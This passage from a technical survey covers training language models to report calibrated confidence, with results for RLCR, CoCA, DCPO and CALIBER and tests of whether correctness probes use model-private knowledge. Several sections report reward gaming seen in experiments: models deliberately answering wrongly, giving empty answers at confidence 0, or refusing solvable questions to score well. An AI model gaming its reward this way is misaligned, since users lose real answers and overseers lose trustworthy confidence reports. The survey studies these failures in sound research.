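which is 0.81 for an answer with a 0.9 chance of being right and 0.16 for one with a 0.4 chance. The answer most likely to be right therefore earns the most.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this property to the squared penalty being bounded, but the weight on correctness matters too. If a right answer added only 0.5 to the reward, the expected reward would be p² − 0.5p. This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the model would get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. RLCR's weight of 1 is the smallest that always prevents this.

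Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and continued training it on the confidence penalty alone, without the correctness term. Its accuracy fell to zero because it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made its Brier score perfect. Applying the penalty only to the text after the answer prevented the collapse.

The proof describes the best possible behaviour but not how quickly training finds it. Under RLCR, the reward for a right answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. The difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1, so a model that correctly states low confidence on hard questions gets little extra reward for answering more of them correctly.

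### Results on familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets, one of 15,000 mathematics problems and one of 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions so that the model would often be unsure. They compared RLCR with a model rewarded only for correctness, whose confidence they measured in several ways, including asking the model, training a linear probe, and fine-tuning a second 7-billion-parameter model on graded answers.

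The table gives averages over three mathematics datasets for the mathematics model. "Other" means six datasets outside the training data for the HotpotQA model and five for the mathematics model.

| Training data | Confidence method | AUROC | Brier | ECE | AUROC, other | Brier, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness reward, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
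| HotpotQA | Correctness reward, probe | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness reward, second model | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR, stated | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness reward, stated | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness reward, probe | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
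| Mathematics | Correctness reward, second model | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR, stated | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

RLCR reduced accuracy only slightly on familiar questions, with 62.1% against 63.0% on HotpotQA and 72.7% against 72.9% in mathematics. But its mathematics estimates were not very informative. Always predicting the model's accuracy on each dataset would give a Brier score of about 0.18, compared with RLCR's 0.17. The supervised second model also ranked answers much better than RLCR did.

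RLCR's advantage is clearer on unfamiliar subjects, although its estimates there are still poor. The HotpotQA model was right on 12% of SimpleQA questions and 91% of CommonsenseQA questions, with ECEs of 0.34 and 0.30. If the errors on each dataset all went in one direction, its average confidence was about 0.46 on SimpleQA and 0.61 on CommonsenseQA, so it was more confident where it was more accurate, but by far too little. Over all six datasets, using the model's accuracy on each dataset as its confidence for every question there would give a Brier score of about 0.17, better than RLCR's 0.21.

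Supervised training on 500 examples of written doubts about a solution, before RLCR, raised the mathematics AUROC to 0.78. It also reduced accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, partly because the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt to warn against this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

### A harsher penalty for confident errors

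*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) uses a logarithmic score instead. The reward is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The expected reward is also highest at q = p, but this score penalizes confident errors far more heavily.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Squared penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
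| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 6.91 |

The last row shows the harshest possible penalty, because q is limited to between 0.001 and 0.999. The reward is also rescaled to run from −1 to 1, which preserves the proportions between these differences.

Suppose an answer has a 0.9 chance of being right. Compared with stating 0.9, stating either 0.8 or 0.999 raises the expected squared penalty by about 0.01. The expected logarithmic penalty rises by 0.04 for 0.8 but by 0.37 for 0.999, so it discourages near-certainty much more strongly than underconfidence with the same squared penalty.

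This harshness is risky if the model can choose its answers. Adding 1 for a right answer makes the expected reward for an honest attempt

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is negative unless p is above about 0.65. Below that, a deliberate error with a confidence of 0 earns more. Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which the model predicts the next draw from five options with unknown probabilities. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time. With the squared score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. The collapse isn't inevitable, however. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version kept an accuracy of 59.5%.

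Bani-Harouni and colleagues generate the answer first and train only the confidence, so the reward can't favour worse answers. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, this reduced ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859. A supervised probe had a similar ECE (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.817).

The comparison with the probe is imperfect because the two methods used different prompts, which produced different answers. For Llama, 63% of the answers with a stated confidence were right, compared with 59% of those the probe scored. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 42% and 25%. On medical exam questions, which were not in the training data, the trained Llama model had an ECE of 0.115 and an AUROC of 0.665, both better than the probe's 0.210 and 0.551.

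### The group's success rate as a target

Many researchers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. The fraction of correct responses in the group therefore estimates marginal accuracy without extra sampling. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question, which gives a standard error of 0.08 at a marginal accuracy of 0.7. The estimate also stays current as the model changes, whereas labels for supervised fine-tuning go out of date.

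Replacing c in the confidence penalty with the group's success rate can change what the model learns. The table shows the best q for the remainder question with 32 responses.

| When the model states q | Target: its own outcome | Target: the group's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| After a theorem trace | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| After multiplying by hand | 0.40 | 0.69 |

With the group target, even a confidence stated after the answer estimates marginal accuracy. The small differences from 0.70 arise because each response is one of the 32 used to compute its own target.

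When a model states its confidence q before reasoning, the group's success rate and a single outcome have the same best q in expectation, but the single outcome is a noisier target. Finlay and colleagues argue instead that this confidence needs the group's success rate and that a single outcome doesn't match it. The choice of target matters when the model states its confidence after the answer, because training on the group's success rate then teaches it to ignore almost everything the trace shows about whether the answer is correct.

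CALIBER has the model state its confidence before and after reasoning. The first statement is trained towards the group target and the second towards the outcome of that attempt. Experiments compared it with simpler combinations on mathematics problems, using models with 7 and 30 billion parameters.

| Position and target | ECE, 7B | Brier, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | Brier, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
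| After, own outcome (RLCR) | 0.092 | 0.142 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.807 |
| After, group rate | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.114 | 0.787 |
| After, half of each | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.115 | 0.811 |
| Before, group rate | 0.070 | 0.151 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.508 |
| Both (CALIBER) | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.797 |

CALIBER did best with the smaller model, but with the larger one RLCR had the best Brier score. Finlay and colleagues used the same 1,000 problems to choose which training checkpoint to report, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. They scored only CALIBER's second confidence, so the results don't show how well its first estimates marginal accuracy.

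The swapped version, with the group target after the answer, gave similar results for the 7B model, with an ECE of 0.024, but raised the 30B model's ECE from 0.022 to 0.087. Reasoning seems to change the estimate only slightly. On datasets outside mathematics, the confidence the 7B model stated after answering was on average 5.0 percentage points higher than before reasoning when the answer was right, and 3.6 points lower when it was wrong.

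### Stating confidence first

In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to state its confidence only before reasoning. Their method, CoCA, applies the confidence reward to the confidence tokens and the correctness reward to the answer tokens. They compare it directly with the supervised route, using a two-layer probe on a model trained only for accuracy.

| Model, mathematics | AUROC, CoCA | AUROC, probe | Brier, CoCA | Brier, probe | Accuracy, CoCA | Accuracy, probe's model |
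|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 36.9% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 44.9% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 47.9% | 50.2% |

Neither CoCA nor the probe is clearly ahead on familiar data. CoCA had slightly lower Brier scores throughout, but it was 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points less accurate. For the largest model, the probe ranked answers considerably better.

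CoCA gives its estimate after about 10 tokens, whereas RLCR took about 840 on mathematics problems. In that comparison, RLCR's AUROC was 0.85 and CoCA's was 0.73. Some of this AUROC gap is unavoidable, because a confidence stated before the answer can't distinguish between right and wrong answers to the same question.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B with their supervised method, CalibSFT, and with several kinds of reinforcement learning. They also tested CalibSFT followed by each kind of reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks.

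| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.173 | 0.142 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.144 | 0.145 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.128 | 0.086 |
| CoCA only | 63.6% | 0.807 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| CalibSFT, then CoCA | 65.1% | 0.856 | 0.161 | 0.185 |
| DCPO only | 64.7% | 0.782 | 0.147 | 0.122 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.851 | 0.128 | 0.104 |

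The supervised method and RLCR were equally well calibrated, but RLCR ranked answers better and made the model more accurate. Using both was better than using either alone.

DCPO, introduced by Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, uses a mixture of the response's own outcome and the group's success rate as its target. Like CoCA, it rewards the reasoning and the confidence separately. They chose separate rewards because they proved that if an overconfident model tends to be more confident when it is right, a training step that makes confident responses rarer also makes correct ones rarer.

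In Ma and colleagues' experiments, separating the rewards with DCPO made Qwen3-8B 4.3 percentage points more accurate than RLCR did. Wang and colleagues didn't find this advantage with the same model. In their experiments, RLCR was slightly more accurate than both DCPO and training for correctness alone, which reached 64.2% accuracy. The conflict that Ma and colleagues describe may be real, but how much it reduces accuracy seems to depend on the training setup.

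### Why training gets stuck

Wang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning pushes a model toward a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already writes it. Suppose the right confidence is 0.6, but the model writes 0.95 in 99% of responses and 0.6 in 1%. The push toward 0.6 is about 25 times weaker than if the model wrote each value half the time, and a group of 32 responses has a 28% chance of containing at least one 0.6.

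This is why starting from CalibSFT's wider range of numbers helps. Without CalibSFT, RLCR reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE during training but didn't improve its AUROC. The resulting model's average confidence was only 9.7% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, although its accuracy was 39.1% lower.

The group target makes the problem worse when the model states its confidence first. If all responses to a question start with nearly the same number, they get nearly the same confidence reward, and GRPO has almost no differences to learn from. Correctness varies much more within the group, so it dominates training. To prevent this, Finlay and colleagues trained only the first confidence for the initial 400 of 500 steps with the 7B model and the initial 100 with the 30B model.

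When Li and colleagues trained a model in the opposite order, first for accuracy and then only for confidence, it began refusing to answer. For example, when given two parallel vectors and asked for a missing coordinate, it asked for more context and stated a confidence of 0.003. Refusing can score well on confidence because, if every response in a group fails, the success rate is zero and a confidence near zero is almost exactly right.

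### What the training costs

One pass through the HotpotQA questions with 32 responses each takes 640,000 generations, nearly as many as sampling 100 answers to every GSM8K training question. Each training run took Bani-Harouni and colleagues seven days on one GPU. Zollo and colleagues trained their probe with only 800 generations. Stored samples can also be reused to train any number of probes, while reinforcement learning has to generate new ones as the model changes.

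Someone who already plans to train a model for accuracy with GRPO has to generate and grade the groups anyway, so a confidence reward adds little compute beyond generating the text that states the confidence. That text can still make responses much longer when the model is used. On HotpotQA, RLCR's responses averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the model trained only for correctness, mostly because the RLCR model writes an analysis of its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, the average fell to 113 tokens and ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

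## Does the predictor use knowledge only the model itself has?

A predictor trained on a model's record of right and wrong answers may be accurate because it detects something private to the model, such as a hidden state that differs depending on whether the model remembers a fact. Or it may have learned which questions are hard, which an outsider could also learn from the questions and grades. In the remainder example, a predictor could output 0.7 because the hidden state indicates that the model is about to use Fermat's little theorem, or because models of this size solve about 70% of such problems.

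Difficulty can also be specific to one model. Anyone who reads a model's graded answers might notice that it does badly on Portuguese history. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor and colleagues compare this to a spreadsheet of how often a friend makes mistakes in each language. You can use the spreadsheet without speaking any of the languages. So a predictor that fits one model better than another may not be using knowledge only the model has.

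### Swapping the model behind the predictor

The usual test trains two predictors, one built on model A and one on model B, on A's record of right and wrong answers. Both see the same labels, so both can learn which kinds of questions A tends to get wrong. If knowledge only A has helps, the predictor built on A should predict A's accuracy better. If only the difficulty of the questions matters, the two should do equally well, unless one model is a better base for predictors in general.

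To remove that last effect, one can repeat the test with B's record. If s(B→A) is the score of a predictor built on B that forecasts A, the average self-advantage is

½ [s(A→A) − s(B→A)] + ½ [s(B→B) − s(A→B)]

If B is simply the better base, this lowers the first bracket and raises the second by the same amount, so it cancels.

Kadavath and colleagues ran this test in 2022 with two 12-billion-parameter models of the same architecture. Model A had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The table shows the AUROC of P(IK), their question-only estimate, on TriviaQA.

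| Predictor built on | Forecasting A | Forecasting B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

The formula gives a self-advantage of 0.013. One explanation is that B is a slightly better base and each model also has a slight advantage in predicting itself. The two effects would then cancel when forecasting A and add up when forecasting B. But this is one pair of models with no error estimates, so chance variation in training could also explain the pattern.

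A second test used only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the 650 that only A got right, P(IK) averaged 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On the 826 that only B got right, it averaged 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. In both cases, the average was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the model that answered correctly. However, each predictor in this test had trained on its own model's record, so it may just have learned which topics that model is good at.

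### Predictors built on other models

A probe on a model's hidden states can predict the model's accuracy well without using knowledge only the model has, because those states also reflect how hard a problem looks. The probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted how hard people find a problem much better than they predicted the model's success rate. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar gap, with scores of 0.88 for human difficulty ratings of competition problems and 0.58 for GSM8K ratings based on other models' attempts. Noise in the model-based labels may explain part of both gaps.

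Other models can also judge finished answers. When Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned models for this task, Mistral 7B was better at ranking LLaMA-2 7B's answers than LLaMA-2 7B itself. To measure how much a predictor learns from the question alone, they replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original labels, so the predictor could learn only which questions tend to go with errors. It did about as well as a small network trained on unchanged hidden states, but much worse than a predictor trained on the real answers. Recognizing hard questions therefore explains some of the success and judging the answer explains much of the rest, and an outside model that knows the subject can do both.

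In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. When the predictors were given the responses, Qwen was better at predicting both models' correctness, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. When they were given only the questions, the two did about equally well.

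In the question-only test by Xiao and colleagues, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would do just as well. The similar scores are therefore little evidence about whether Llama uses private knowledge.

They also trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models together. This general predictor takes as input the question, the response and the name of the model that wrote it. For each of the eight models, it beat the predictor trained only on that model's record, by an average of 0.041 in AUROC. Even on Qwen3-8B's own answers, it reached 0.867, compared with 0.835 for the Qwen3-8B predictor trained only on its own record. Each single-record predictor had about an eighth as much data, so some of the gain may come from the larger training set.

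The model's name made little difference to the ranking. For a predictor given only the question, the chosen option and the model's name, removing the name lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what this predictor learned therefore applies to many models.

Predictors without access to a reasoning model's hidden states can also do well. Zollo and colleagues tested a version of BASC, their method of learning from pairs of answers, that replaces the model's hidden states with embeddings of the question and response from Gemma-3-4B-it, a small unrelated model. AUROC was 0.705 with these embeddings and 0.708 with the model's own states, and the Brier score was 0.159 with both. The hidden states may still contain more than a logistic regression could learn from 200 questions.

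Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, had GPT-4o-mini read reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1-32B. GPT-4o-mini listed the answers considered in each trace and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to give each one. The spread of these probabilities was the measure of uncertainty. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence.

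Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no directly accessible sense of its uncertainty, which has to emerge through reasoning. Their other evidence is that stated confidence without reasoning had an AUROC of only 0.56. But a probe could find information in the model's hidden states that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, and they didn't test one. The reader's scores also had a rank correlation of only 0.57 with DeepSeek's, so the two may have relied partly on different evidence. With 270 questions, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.02, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest advantage for DeepSeek over the reader.

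An outside model can also predict success before there is an answer to read. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained Qwen models to predict how often Kimi K2.6, a model from another family, answers correctly given a question and some evidence. Each label was the share of ten sampled answers that were correct, so the Qwen models were estimating marginal accuracy. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat Kimi's own trained estimate in Brier score on two medical datasets and one set of multi-document questions. A 4-billion-parameter model did much worse than Kimi. The multi-document task suits outside models because success depends largely on whether the evidence includes one decisive paragraph, which any capable reader can check.

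### Questions on which models disagree

Two predictors can have the same AUROC while using different information, so combining hidden states with outside signals is a more direct test of whether hidden states add anything. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined them with signals from the models' outputs. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, but the output signals were already close to perfect there. Hidden states therefore add to those particular signals, though a strong outside reader might have supplied the same information.

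*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) gives another reason why ties are misleading. In its experiments, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Suppose a probe could predict perfectly from B's hidden states whether B will succeed. For about 80% of factual questions, the same prediction would also be correct for A, because B's private knowledge would stand in for A's even though the probe had no information about A.

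They therefore trained probes on all questions and also tested them separately on questions that only one of the two models got right. The probes read only the question. The table shows the AUROC of a probe on the model's own hidden states minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's hidden states, averaged over layers.

| Model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
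|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

Across all questions, only Gemma has a clear self-advantage, and its hidden states were also the best at predicting the other models. On the factual disagreements, every model in the table has a self-advantage, and all eight differences are statistically significant. General strength can't explain these advantages, because each model does best at predicting itself. A third factual dataset, Mintaka, gave weaker results once Qwen3-32B was included.

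This is good evidence that hidden states contain some private knowledge, but the amount is small. Ashuach and colleagues also report each difference as a share of the distance from the outside probe's AUROC to 1. Gemma's 0.034 on TriviaQA is 6.8% of that distance, so the outside probe must have scored about 0.50 and Gemma's self-probe about 0.53. By the same calculation, the self-probes in the table had AUROCs of roughly 0.49 to 0.57 on factual disagreements. Using the best layer instead of the average raises the highest figure to only about 0.61, so even a probe with access to the model's own hidden states can barely predict which of these questions the model will get right.

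The selection also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On these questions A succeeds exactly when B fails, so any private sign that B knows the answer pushes the outside probe toward the wrong prediction about A. That would widen the gap between the probes even if A's own probe were no better than chance. The gap would still be evidence of private knowledge, since probes that detected only difficulty would score the same, but it overstates how much a self-probe gains on ordinary questions.

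There was no self-advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success there depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can read. Timing may also matter. A model can retrieve a fact while reading a question, which fits the growth of the factual advantage from the early-to-middle layers onward. But a model does most of a long calculation in its reasoning trace, so there may be little private information for a probe to find before the trace begins. Probes on the trace would need their own cross-model test.

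### Private knowledge of what?

A model can have private information about its answer that doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct. In question C, every run gives 6, but the correct answer is 8. The hidden states might show high confidence in 6, and a predictor that relied on this signal would wrongly predict high accuracy.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found signs that predictors use knowledge only the model itself has. They fine-tuned ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions, then compared each prediction with the model's accuracy, which is the probability it gives to the correct option, and with its consistency, which is how concentrated its probabilities are on a few options. On unfamiliar medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy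 (0.81). On arithmetic problems close to the training data, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

They describe consistency as first-person knowledge, because the model can read it from its own state for any question. Tracking accuracy is more like third-person knowledge, which an observer could learn from the model's record on similar questions. This explanation fits the results, but confirming it would take a cross-model test, because an outside model might also learn which questions another model answers inconsistently.

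*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. When the two clearly conflicted, ordinary correctness probes often ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. In all four models tested, the signal for the model's own judgement carried over between mathematics and factual recall, but the signal for actual correctness did not. The part of a probe's signal that is available only from the model itself may therefore be mostly the model's opinion of its answer.

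### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

Similar tests of whether models can predict their own behaviour have produced conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behaviour better than explanations by models from other families that gave the same answers, even when those models were stronger. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict each other's behaviour as well as their own. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a separate model that read records of other models' past behaviour predicted their behaviour better (a correlation of 0.28) than they did themselves from the same records (0.19).

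A model's advantage at predicting itself may also have a simpler cause than introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and nothing is more similar to a model than itself. If so, a closely related model should predict it nearly as well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a linear probe on the input embeddings, which come before the model's processing, matched the model's own performance on the tests it covered. Success at those tests therefore doesn't require access to the model's later internal states.

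### Closed models and new versions

Users of closed models can't read the hidden states, but the evidence suggests that they lose little on ordinary questions by training an outside model on graded answers. In the table above, the self-probe's advantage on all questions together was never more than 0.021. If a predictor needed private knowledge, these users would have to rely on stated confidence or repeated sampling. The outside model does add computation, because Gemma-3-4B-it has to read the whole question and response, whereas a probe uses hidden states that the answering model has already computed. A small outside model may also not be good enough, as Li and colleagues found with their 4-billion-parameter predictor.

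When a company updates a model, a probe trained on the old version's hidden states may stop working, because training changes those states. An outside predictor can still read the new version's answers. Xiao and colleagues tested their general predictor on two models that were not in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.876 for Phi-3-mini and 0.877 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.853 and 0.876 for predictors trained on those models' own records. These results are encouraging, but the predictor read the responses, so it could partly check the answers instead of relying on what it had learned about other models.

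If an update raises a model's accuracy on a group of history questions from 0.4 to 0.7, an outside predictor that sees only the question and was trained on the model's earlier results will still output 0.4, because the questions look the same as before. Grading a few hundred new answers and refitting an isotonic curve could correct the average, but it wouldn't show which questions the update had fixed. The old and new versions disagree on those questions, and the outside probes of Ashuach and colleagues were close to chance on disagreements between models.

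## Do the estimates hold on subjects outside the training data?

An estimator trained on trivia and school mathematics will eventually receive questions about chemistry or tax law. It may then stop ranking questions by how often the model gets them right, or it may still rank them correctly but give probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

Suppose a model's marginal accuracies on four new questions are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

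| Predictor | Predictions | Brier score | Brier score after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The shifted predictor has the worse raw score, but adding 0.3 to each prediction makes it perfect, and no correction can make the constant one distinguish between questions. When the target is marginal accuracy, the Brier score is the sum of two terms:

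Brier score = (mean prediction − mean accuracy)² + variance of the errors

The first term measures the shift. A bad score on a new subject could come from either term, so it doesn't show which failure occurred.

Experiments in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) produced both failures. Kadavath and colleagues tested the trivia-trained version of P(IK), their question-only predictor, on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python functions. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

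| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained predictor ranked questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times what it reached after training on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it could barely rank the questions and gave almost all of them a low probability. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 0.5.

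Only the GSM8K row tests whether broader training helps on a task that neither version had seen. The ranking improved from 0.624 to 0.752. Calibration also improved, but the errors changed from mostly underconfidence in the trivia-trained version to overconfidence in the broader one. The two GSM8K Brier scores are less informative because the model got most of these problems wrong and both versions gave most of the problems low probabilities.

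### Question-only probes on seven datasets

Yang and colleagues ran a much larger test. For each of three models, they trained a separate question-only probe on each of seven datasets and tested each probe on all seven. The table shows the Brier scores for gpt-oss-20b, with marginal accuracy as the target.

| Trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
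| TriviaQA | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.107 | 0.151 |
| SimpleQA | 0.569 | 0.026 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.385 | 0.728 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.257 | 0.863 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.125 | 0.133 | 0.227 |
| MATH | 0.227 | 0.803 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.253 | 0.104 | 0.154 |
| AIME | 0.239 | 0.779 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.152 |
| MMLU | 0.174 | 0.273 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.189 | 0.088 | 0.149 |
| GPQA | 0.222 | 0.758 | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.131 | 0.095 | 0.146 |
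| *Random guess* | 0.264 | 0.301 | 0.320 | 0.306 | 0.237 | 0.302 | 0.239 |
| *Model's mean accuracy* | 65.1% | 3.9% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 69.1% | 84.4% | 67.0% |

Across the three models, the probe did worse than random guessing in 33 of the 126 cases where it was trained on one dataset and tested on another. SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions, was the training or test set in 25 of those 33. In the 90 cases that didn't involve SimpleQA, the probe did worse than random guessing in only 8.

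The model's success rates explain why SimpleQA causes so much trouble. gpt-oss-20b is right 3.9% of the time on SimpleQA and 95.8% of the time on GSM8K. A predictor that always said 3.9% would have a Brier score on GSM8K of at least

(0.958 − 0.039)² = 0.844

plus the variance of accuracy between GSM8K questions, which is small. The SimpleQA-trained probe scored 0.853. It had largely carried over the success rate of its training data and hardly reacted to the fact that the new questions were easy.

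We can repeat the calculation for the other probes when they are tested on SimpleQA.

| Trained on | Model's accuracy there | Score on SimpleQA if the probe always predicted that accuracy (approximate) | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65.1% | 0.38 | 0.089 |
| GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.85 | 0.863 |
| MATH | 95.7% | 0.85 | 0.803 |
| AIME | 69.1% | 0.43 | 0.779 |
| MMLU | 84.4% | 0.65 | 0.273 |
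| GPQA | 67.0% | 0.40 | 0.758 |

The GSM8K and MATH probes kept predicting almost their old rates, while the TriviaQA and MMLU probes lowered their predictions a great deal on the harder questions. The AIME and GPQA probes did worse than they would have by carrying over the listed rate. The AIME probe may have done worse because it trained on problems from 1983 to 2023, which are probably easier for the model than the 2024 to 2026 problems used for the listed 69.1%. The GPQA probe could score 0.758 only if its predictions on SimpleQA averaged at least 0.72, so it seems to have predicted higher accuracy on these questions than on the ones it trained on.

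Good scores in the grid can be just as misleading. Six of the seven probes scored 0.033 or less on GSM8K, and three of those trained on other datasets did slightly better than the probe trained on GSM8K. But the model answers nearly every GSM8K question correctly, so a probe can score well there just by giving high estimates. A predictor that always gave 100% would score at most 0.042.

Yang and colleagues report only Brier scores for these transfers. The very large errors must come mostly from estimates that are too high or too low overall, since accuracy hardly varies between questions within SimpleQA or GSM8K. Where the scores are moderate, we would need a rank correlation to tell whether the probe still put the questions in the right order.

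### From trivia to mathematics, and from easy to hard

Trivia-trained probes were less reliable on mathematics for the two smaller models. For Qwen3-8B, the TriviaQA probe scored 0.241 on GSM8K, slightly worse than always answering 0.5. Always answering 0.6, the model's success rate on TriviaQA, would have scored about 0.15, so the probe must have predicted lower accuracy on easy arithmetic problems than on trivia. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that question-only probes trained on trivia did poorly on mathematical reasoning.

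Within mathematics, the probes for two of the three models still predicted accuracy well on harder problems. Qwen3-8B answers 83% of MATH-500 questions correctly but only 21% of recent AIME problems, so predicting 83% for every AIME problem would give a Brier score of about 0.50. The MATH-trained probe scored 0.077 on AIME, compared with 0.058 for a probe trained on AIME and about 0.11 for always predicting 21%. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the MATH-trained probe scored 0.120, compared with 0.109 for the AIME-trained probe and about 0.16 for always predicting the model's average AIME accuracy. Both MATH-trained probes had apparently learned some sign of difficulty that also applied to competition problems.

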